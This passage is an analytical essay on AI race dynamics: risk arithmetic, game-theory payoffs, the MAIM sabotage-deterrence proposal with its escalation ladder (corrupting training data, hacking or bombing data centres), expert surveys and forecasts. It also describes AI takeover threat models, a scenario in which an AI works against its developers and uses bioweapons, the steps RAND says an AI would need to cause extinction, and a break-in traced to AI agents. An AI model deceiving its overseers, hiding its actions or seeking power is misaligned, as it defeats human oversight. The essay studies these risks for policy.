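A lead makes the world safer only if it removes more risk than the hurry to gain it adds. Suppose a country that took its time would face a 20 percent risk of catastrophe when it built superintelligence. Hurrying creates a separate risk along the way, from an accident or a war, but the resulting lead then cuts the 20 percent by some fraction. With these invented numbers, the lead has to achieve the following cuts just to keep the total risk at 20 percent:

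| Risk added by hurrying | Cut needed if the lead is certain | Cut needed if there is an even chance of a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 21% | 42% |
| 10% | 44% | 89% |
| 15% | 71% | No cut is enough |

If r is the risk without hurrying and h is the risk that hurrying adds, the required cut is h(1 − r)/[r(1 − h)]. Dividing this by the probability of getting the lead gives the last column. For example, if h is 10 percent and the lead is guaranteed, the lead must reduce the 20 percent risk to about 11 percent.

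Aschenbrenner's case is strongest in the top row. If today's systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, a country can hurry now at little risk and be cautious later. But hurrying early can make the later stage more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a race that doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI then lasts half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their work. They reach the dangerous stage knowing less, which raises the 20 percent itself.

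Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer who can stop. A test that detects dangerous abilities achieves little if the company has to continue anyway. And alignment would not keep a government from misusing an obedient AI, or keep a state that is losing the race from starting a war. Those dangers call for laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however good the software is.

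A country can also gain a lead by slowing its rival, as Amodei hopes to do with chip controls while American companies slow down too. This avoids much of the risk of hurrying. It also makes more sense than a sprint, because the plan from the start is to use the lead to slow down.

The table leaves out the harm of losing to a rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that could build superintelligence now, with a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. The government sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the US waits. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it decides to build now.

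The result depends heavily on that comparison. Suppose a Chinese project also had a one in ten chance of going out of control, and that loss of control meant extinction. Waiting would then carry a 2 percent risk of extinction and an 18 percent risk of Chinese dominance. Waiting would be the better choice if dominance were less than about 44 percent as bad as extinction. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent would make waiting better even for a government that thought dominance as bad as extinction.

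The physicist Arthur Compton made a similar comparison when his colleagues considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

### Whether the rival would race anyway

One side can hope to win an ordinary arms race, but Katja Grace objected in Time in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the competitors to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one of them sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. Tan's model gave the same result for players who each believed that their own AI was the safer one.

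Grace argues that whether rushing is a mistake depends on how much safety a slower pace would add, how bad it is to come second and how competitors respond. She also warns that the people in the race have different stakes from everyone else. Most of the public has little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on how the rival responds. They start with payoffs that favour racing whatever the other country does. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that being first would bring dominance. A country whose AI was at level 30 might dominate one at level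 15, but not one only slightly behind.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the new payoffs give a country little reason to hold back, because racing never does worse than restraint. If the rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that each country's choice affects the other's. If racing is certain to make the rival race too, its payoff is 1. Holding back has a payoff of 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races anyway, so holding back is the better choice if the chance of the rival racing anyway is below two-thirds. They use these numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold is not an estimate. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. But the evidence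 that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence is weak, and an American sprint could lead it to do so.

A country that is ahead can also make its rival's AI safer by sharing what it learns. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so alignment methods might spread even without a treaty. But some of these methods may also make AI more capable.

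### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects the plan for an American victory because its authors don't believe China would wait for it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would threaten China whether it failed or succeeded. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China would suffer along with everyone else, and if they kept control, China would be at their mercy. China would therefore try to sabotage the project before it was finished, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

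They describe an escalation ladder with roughly five steps:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and find out what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the plants that power them.
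5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training is so unpredictable that a laboratory might blame a sabotaged model's poor performance on bad luck. Secret attacks like this can delay a project, but they can't deter a government that hasn't noticed them. Deterrence requires the other side to know that more attacks will follow, so the strategy also calls for each side to make its readiness to attack well known.

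The paper replies to the charge that it advocates attacks on other countries. It describes itself as an analysis of a situation that is already taking shape, like strategists' analyses of nuclear deterrence, which didn't imply that they wanted a nuclear war. It argues that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only governments that understand their position. The standoff isn't meant to last for ever, and the hope is that it will give both sides a reason to accept inspections and eventually allow several countries to build superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

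### What the threat needs in order to work

For MAIM to work, each country would have to see what the other was building. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, because one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let spies into most companies' projects. They recommend security that could stop well-funded terrorists but not the best foreign intelligence services, so the superpowers could still watch each other. But the same gaps would let China copy the best American models, which would make it hard for the United States to rely on both MAIM and a lead.

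Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were less confident that rivals could see each other's AI progress in their 2025 reply, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Software progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch. Even OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a foreign spy would usually know less than the company.

The two sides would also need to agree on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. At that speed, a government that needed two months to detect the recursion and decide what to do would face a rival that had made 20 months of progress.

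There would also be no clear starting point. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be under way, since AI does so much of the programming at AI companies. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that deterrence needs a red line that comes earlier and is easier to see. One candidate is the size of a training run. However, a limit low enough to give plenty of warning would also cover ordinary commercial projects, which few governments would threaten to bomb.

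The sabotage also has to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defenders have few good options, because they cannot protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

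Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think hacking is less reliable than this suggests. Even in wars between countries with strong hackers, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. Companies could also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If hacking stopped working, countries could carry out the threat only with missiles, which would be far more dangerous.

The closest precedent is the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Sabotage delayed the programme but didn't end the dispute, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States escalated to bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the United States and China.

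Hendrycks and colleagues want to control escalation by explaining its steps in advance and putting data centres far from cities. Governments could still misjudge each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that fires missiles at a building because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there. They also cite a lesson from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". A threat to attack can deter a government only if that government believes its rival takes superintelligence seriously enough to attack.

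A long standoff could also lead countries to build AI that is good at outwitting an enemy and gaining power over it, and such systems might be harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as only a possibility, since countries would train AI to serve their own interests with or without a standoff. They don't reject deterrence, because a race also increases the danger of nuclear war, and a delay would give researchers more time to work on alignment. They cannot say whether MAIM would be safer overall than racing.

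### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in a 2025 commentary on MAIM. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack first to stop a project that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to dominance or disaster |
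| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Data centres and time, or more if the conflict spreads |
| What each side must see | Launches and explosions | Progress inside laboratories and data centres |
| What both sides leave exposed | Their populations | Their AI projects |
| What could undermine it | A way to destroy or block the other side's missiles | Well-protected projects, or powerful AI that needs few chips |

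Whether a threat deters a government depends most on how much the government would lose. Suppose it values dominance at 100 and would lose 10 if a rival sabotaged its project. Pursuing dominance is then worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above about 91 percent. If the response were nuclear retaliation, with a loss of 1,000, a chance of just over 9 percent would be enough to deter the government. A threat of ruin can therefore work even if it is unlikely to be carried out, which may be why the top of the ladder includes targets unrelated to AI. But threatening those targets brings back the danger of a wider war.

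MAIM would probably also become less effective over time, because better algorithms would weaken it as they weaken limits on chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI temporarily but not stop it permanently. A nuclear arsenal hidden in submarines does not have this problem, because cheaper bombs would not make retaliation less terrible.

Later in 2025, Hendrycks answered his critics in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option", an essay with Adam Khoja. Comparing deterrence with other options is fair, because a treaty also needs some response to cheating. Plan A and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose both include one, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself mentions joint off-switches. Brundage's distinction between enforcing a rule and attacking without one also applies here, and inspectors would be more likely than spies to know whether a country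 had cheated.

The public record from 2026 doesn't fit well with the claim that MAIM already describes how the superpowers deal with each other. If it did, China should have responded to Trump's talk of staying ahead with warnings about American data centres, but Chinese state media complained about export controls instead. As officials described them, neither the incident channel nor the Shenzhen agreement on military AI specified a kind of AI project that would provoke an attack.

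## Expert surveys, forecasts and scenarios

Researchers have often asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, but have hardly ever asked how a race changes that likelihood. Both matter when judging whether a lead, a threat of sabotage or a treaty is worthwhile.

### Where experts rank competition

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about competition using a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. About 20 percent of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the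 survey. The other participants volunteered or came through professional networks.

The experts considered 24 risks and rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build and use AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts who rated it gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6.

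The experts also gave estimates for a world in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
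| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Of these five risks, competition falls by the largest proportion. The experts may think racing is easier to restrain than the other four. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so the experts may have imagined different efforts.

A "catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The financial threshold is low, since the stock-market crash of 2010 briefly wiped out ten times as much. The experts' 16.6 percent is therefore an estimate for all these outcomes together, not for mass death or extinction alone.

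The categories also overlap. If a company rushes out a model that helps terrorists make a weapon, at least three of the risks in the table contribute. So the figures can't be added together, and 16.6 percent is not the amount of danger that would disappear if the race ended. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices.

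After three rounds of discussion, the experts' average expectations of harm were similar, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They agreed more about responsibility, which they assigned mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They saw users and the public as the most exposed, which fits the premise that competitors who rush don't bear all of the resulting harm.

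The participants were mostly specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other researchers. Because 79 percent came from Europe or North America, the results are weak evidence of how Chinese experts see the race. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also treats competition as a reason for companies to neglect risk management, but it doesn't estimate how much this adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

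### Asking AI researchers about extinction

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues answered questions in October 2023. About 15 percent of those contacted replied. AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways, and not everyone saw every version:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
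| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19% |
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

The 5 percent figure is the median, though IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called it a mean. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

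These answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Wording affected the forecast dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

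Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times since 2016, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its methods. She wrote in October 2025 that results from the 2024 round were coming soon. Grace has argued publicly against racing, but the 2023 results don't appear slanted toward that view. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

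Respondents answered all four extinction questions without being told to assume either a race or an agreement to prevent one. The closest question was about which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. But about 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, as DailyAI reported. These answers predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some respondents' views.

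### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting, brought experts together with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for several months in 2022, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. These were the median answers for the period up to 2100:

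| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Saeri and colleagues cite far lower estimates for 2030 from such tournaments, ranging from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. They explain that a disaster had to kill about 800 million people to count in those tournaments, compared with a million in their own study.

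In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who discussed their differences for eight weeks. Neither group changed its estimate much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, so they may be less accurate about the end of the century. They also underestimated recent AI progress. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of what AI will be able to do, but forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its danger. The specialists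 are also a biased sample, because people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks.

Small disagreements about each step of an argument can produce large gaps between final estimates. In a 2022 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps, from whether such systems become feasible by 2070 to whether their takeover would be an existential catastrophe. He gave the steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier steps hold. Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Assigning 90 percent to every step would give a total of 53 percent, and assigning 50 percent would give 1.6 percent.

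Carlsmith's method can also be used to estimate how much a race would add to the risk. His fourth step is that people deploy misaligned systems which then seek power on a damaging scale. If rivalry raised the probability of this step from 65 to 90 percent, his overall risk estimate would rise from about 5 to 7 percent. This example is hypothetical, but researchers could ask experts to estimate the step's probability with and without rivalry.

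### What scenarios add

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known story about an AI race. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls it a "narrative forecast". In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its AI research in 2027. China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

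The story has two endings. In the first, the committee continues development because China is close behind, and by 2030 the AI has used biological weapons to kill nearly everyone. In the second, the committee slows down and people keep control of the AI, but a handful of them gain extraordinary power. The second ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from such a difficult starting point.

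A scenario can show how one decision might lead to another and expose a step that makes no sense, but it can't show how likely the whole sequence is. A scenario with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 percent chance of coming true. Readers tend to forget that each added step makes the whole story less likely. In a 1982 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations than to a break in relations for any reason.

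The project has also moved its date for superintelligence, which arrives by the end of 2027 in *AI 2027* but in 2030 in the version of *AI 2040* without a treaty. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who worked on both, praises the "eerie accuracy" of Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. That record is a reason to take Kokotajlo's view of AI progress seriously, but it doesn't test his view of what a misaligned superintelligence would do.

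Other groups describe several possible futures to avoid focusing attention on just one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios using a systematic method, then revised them with feedback from independent experts.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

The AI Futures Project's most quoted risk figure is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI development continues at full speed. It comes from the group's August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests American rules to accompany the international plan in *AI 2040*. The post gives the figure "for the sake of example", to show how a regulator might set a limit on risk, and did not derive it from a model or survey. It stresses that both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment are very uncertain.

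The example, from which Gan took several inputs, has three leading companies. At full speed, they would go from automated coding to AI that beats top experts in 18 months. Independent assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75 percent. If the government instead made each company show that its risk was below a set limit, the assessors think the total risk could fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

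The AI Futures Project translates the 40 percent into an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would run a total risk of 42 percent. The full-speed figure equals about 2.5 percent per company per month. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Even the lower limit of 1 percent a month is nearly 14,000 times that hourly risk.

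This is one of the few cases with separate figures for racing and for restraint, but the writers chose both figures themselves. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, questions the comparison, arguing that the danger of a sudden leap in AI may depend less on its speed than on how much people know about alignment when it begins. If so, a country could reduce the risk a lot by learning more about alignment first, even if the leap was fast.

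Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments cooperate by adopting Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox. They report that the plan's developers see only a 5 to 20 percent chance of governments adopting it or something like it. The 15 percent is his actual opinion and the 75 percent is an illustration, so the difference between them doesn't measure what the plan would achieve.

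### Could AI really kill everyone?

Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development dismissed *AI 2040* for assuming that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Few of the researchers surveyed hold a view that strong, and half of them put the chance at 5 percent or less on most versions of the question. A more serious objection is that extinction may be very hard to cause.

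In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined three ways in which AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberately overheating the planet with industrial gases. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole world. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of them would still leave about 800,000 alive. They thought existing nuclear arsenals were unlikely to cause extinction, but they could not rule out the other two routes.

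They concluded that an AI would need to do four things:

- adopt extinction as a goal
- gain control of important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- persuade people to help, or hide what it was doing for long enough
- survive without humans to maintain it

Each of these requirements would be hard to meet, and the preparations could take years, which would give people a chance to notice. This is strong evidence against the idea that an ordinary accident or a single rogue program could cause human extinction. It is weaker evidence against Critch and Krueger's argument, because a dominant system would not need extinction as a goal if it destroyed the conditions for human life as a side effect. The RAND study also considers only extinction, while most of the survey questions also count humanity's permanent loss of power.

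Other sceptics doubt that current methods will produce such a system at all. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't really plan. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." That same year, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, put the chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent.

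The society's respondents answered before the systems of 2026 existed, and AI has improved faster since then than many forecasters expected. LeCun could still be right that something essential is missing, even though AI systems now solve more test problems. If he is right, the world has more time but isn't necessarily safe, because the companies in the race are also funding the search for new methods.

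The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all probability estimates of extinction from AI. In their 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", they argue that a forecaster needs either similar past events to count, as an insurer has, or a well-tested theory to calculate from, as an astronomer has when tracking an asteroid. They say forecasters of extinction from AI have neither and can offer only personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a good record on everyday questions cannot show that a forecaster can tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.01 percent one, because testing that would take thousands of comparable events.

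Estimates of the risk from advanced AI depend on how the question is worded, and months of debate barely change them. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if the leading labs carry on as they are. But a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to give a number, because if it lets a race continue, it is acting as if the risk is acceptable.

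Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better computer security and mandatory incident reporting probably qualify. A halt lasting decades would not be worthwhile if the risk were negligible, so anyone who proposes one has to argue that the danger is large.
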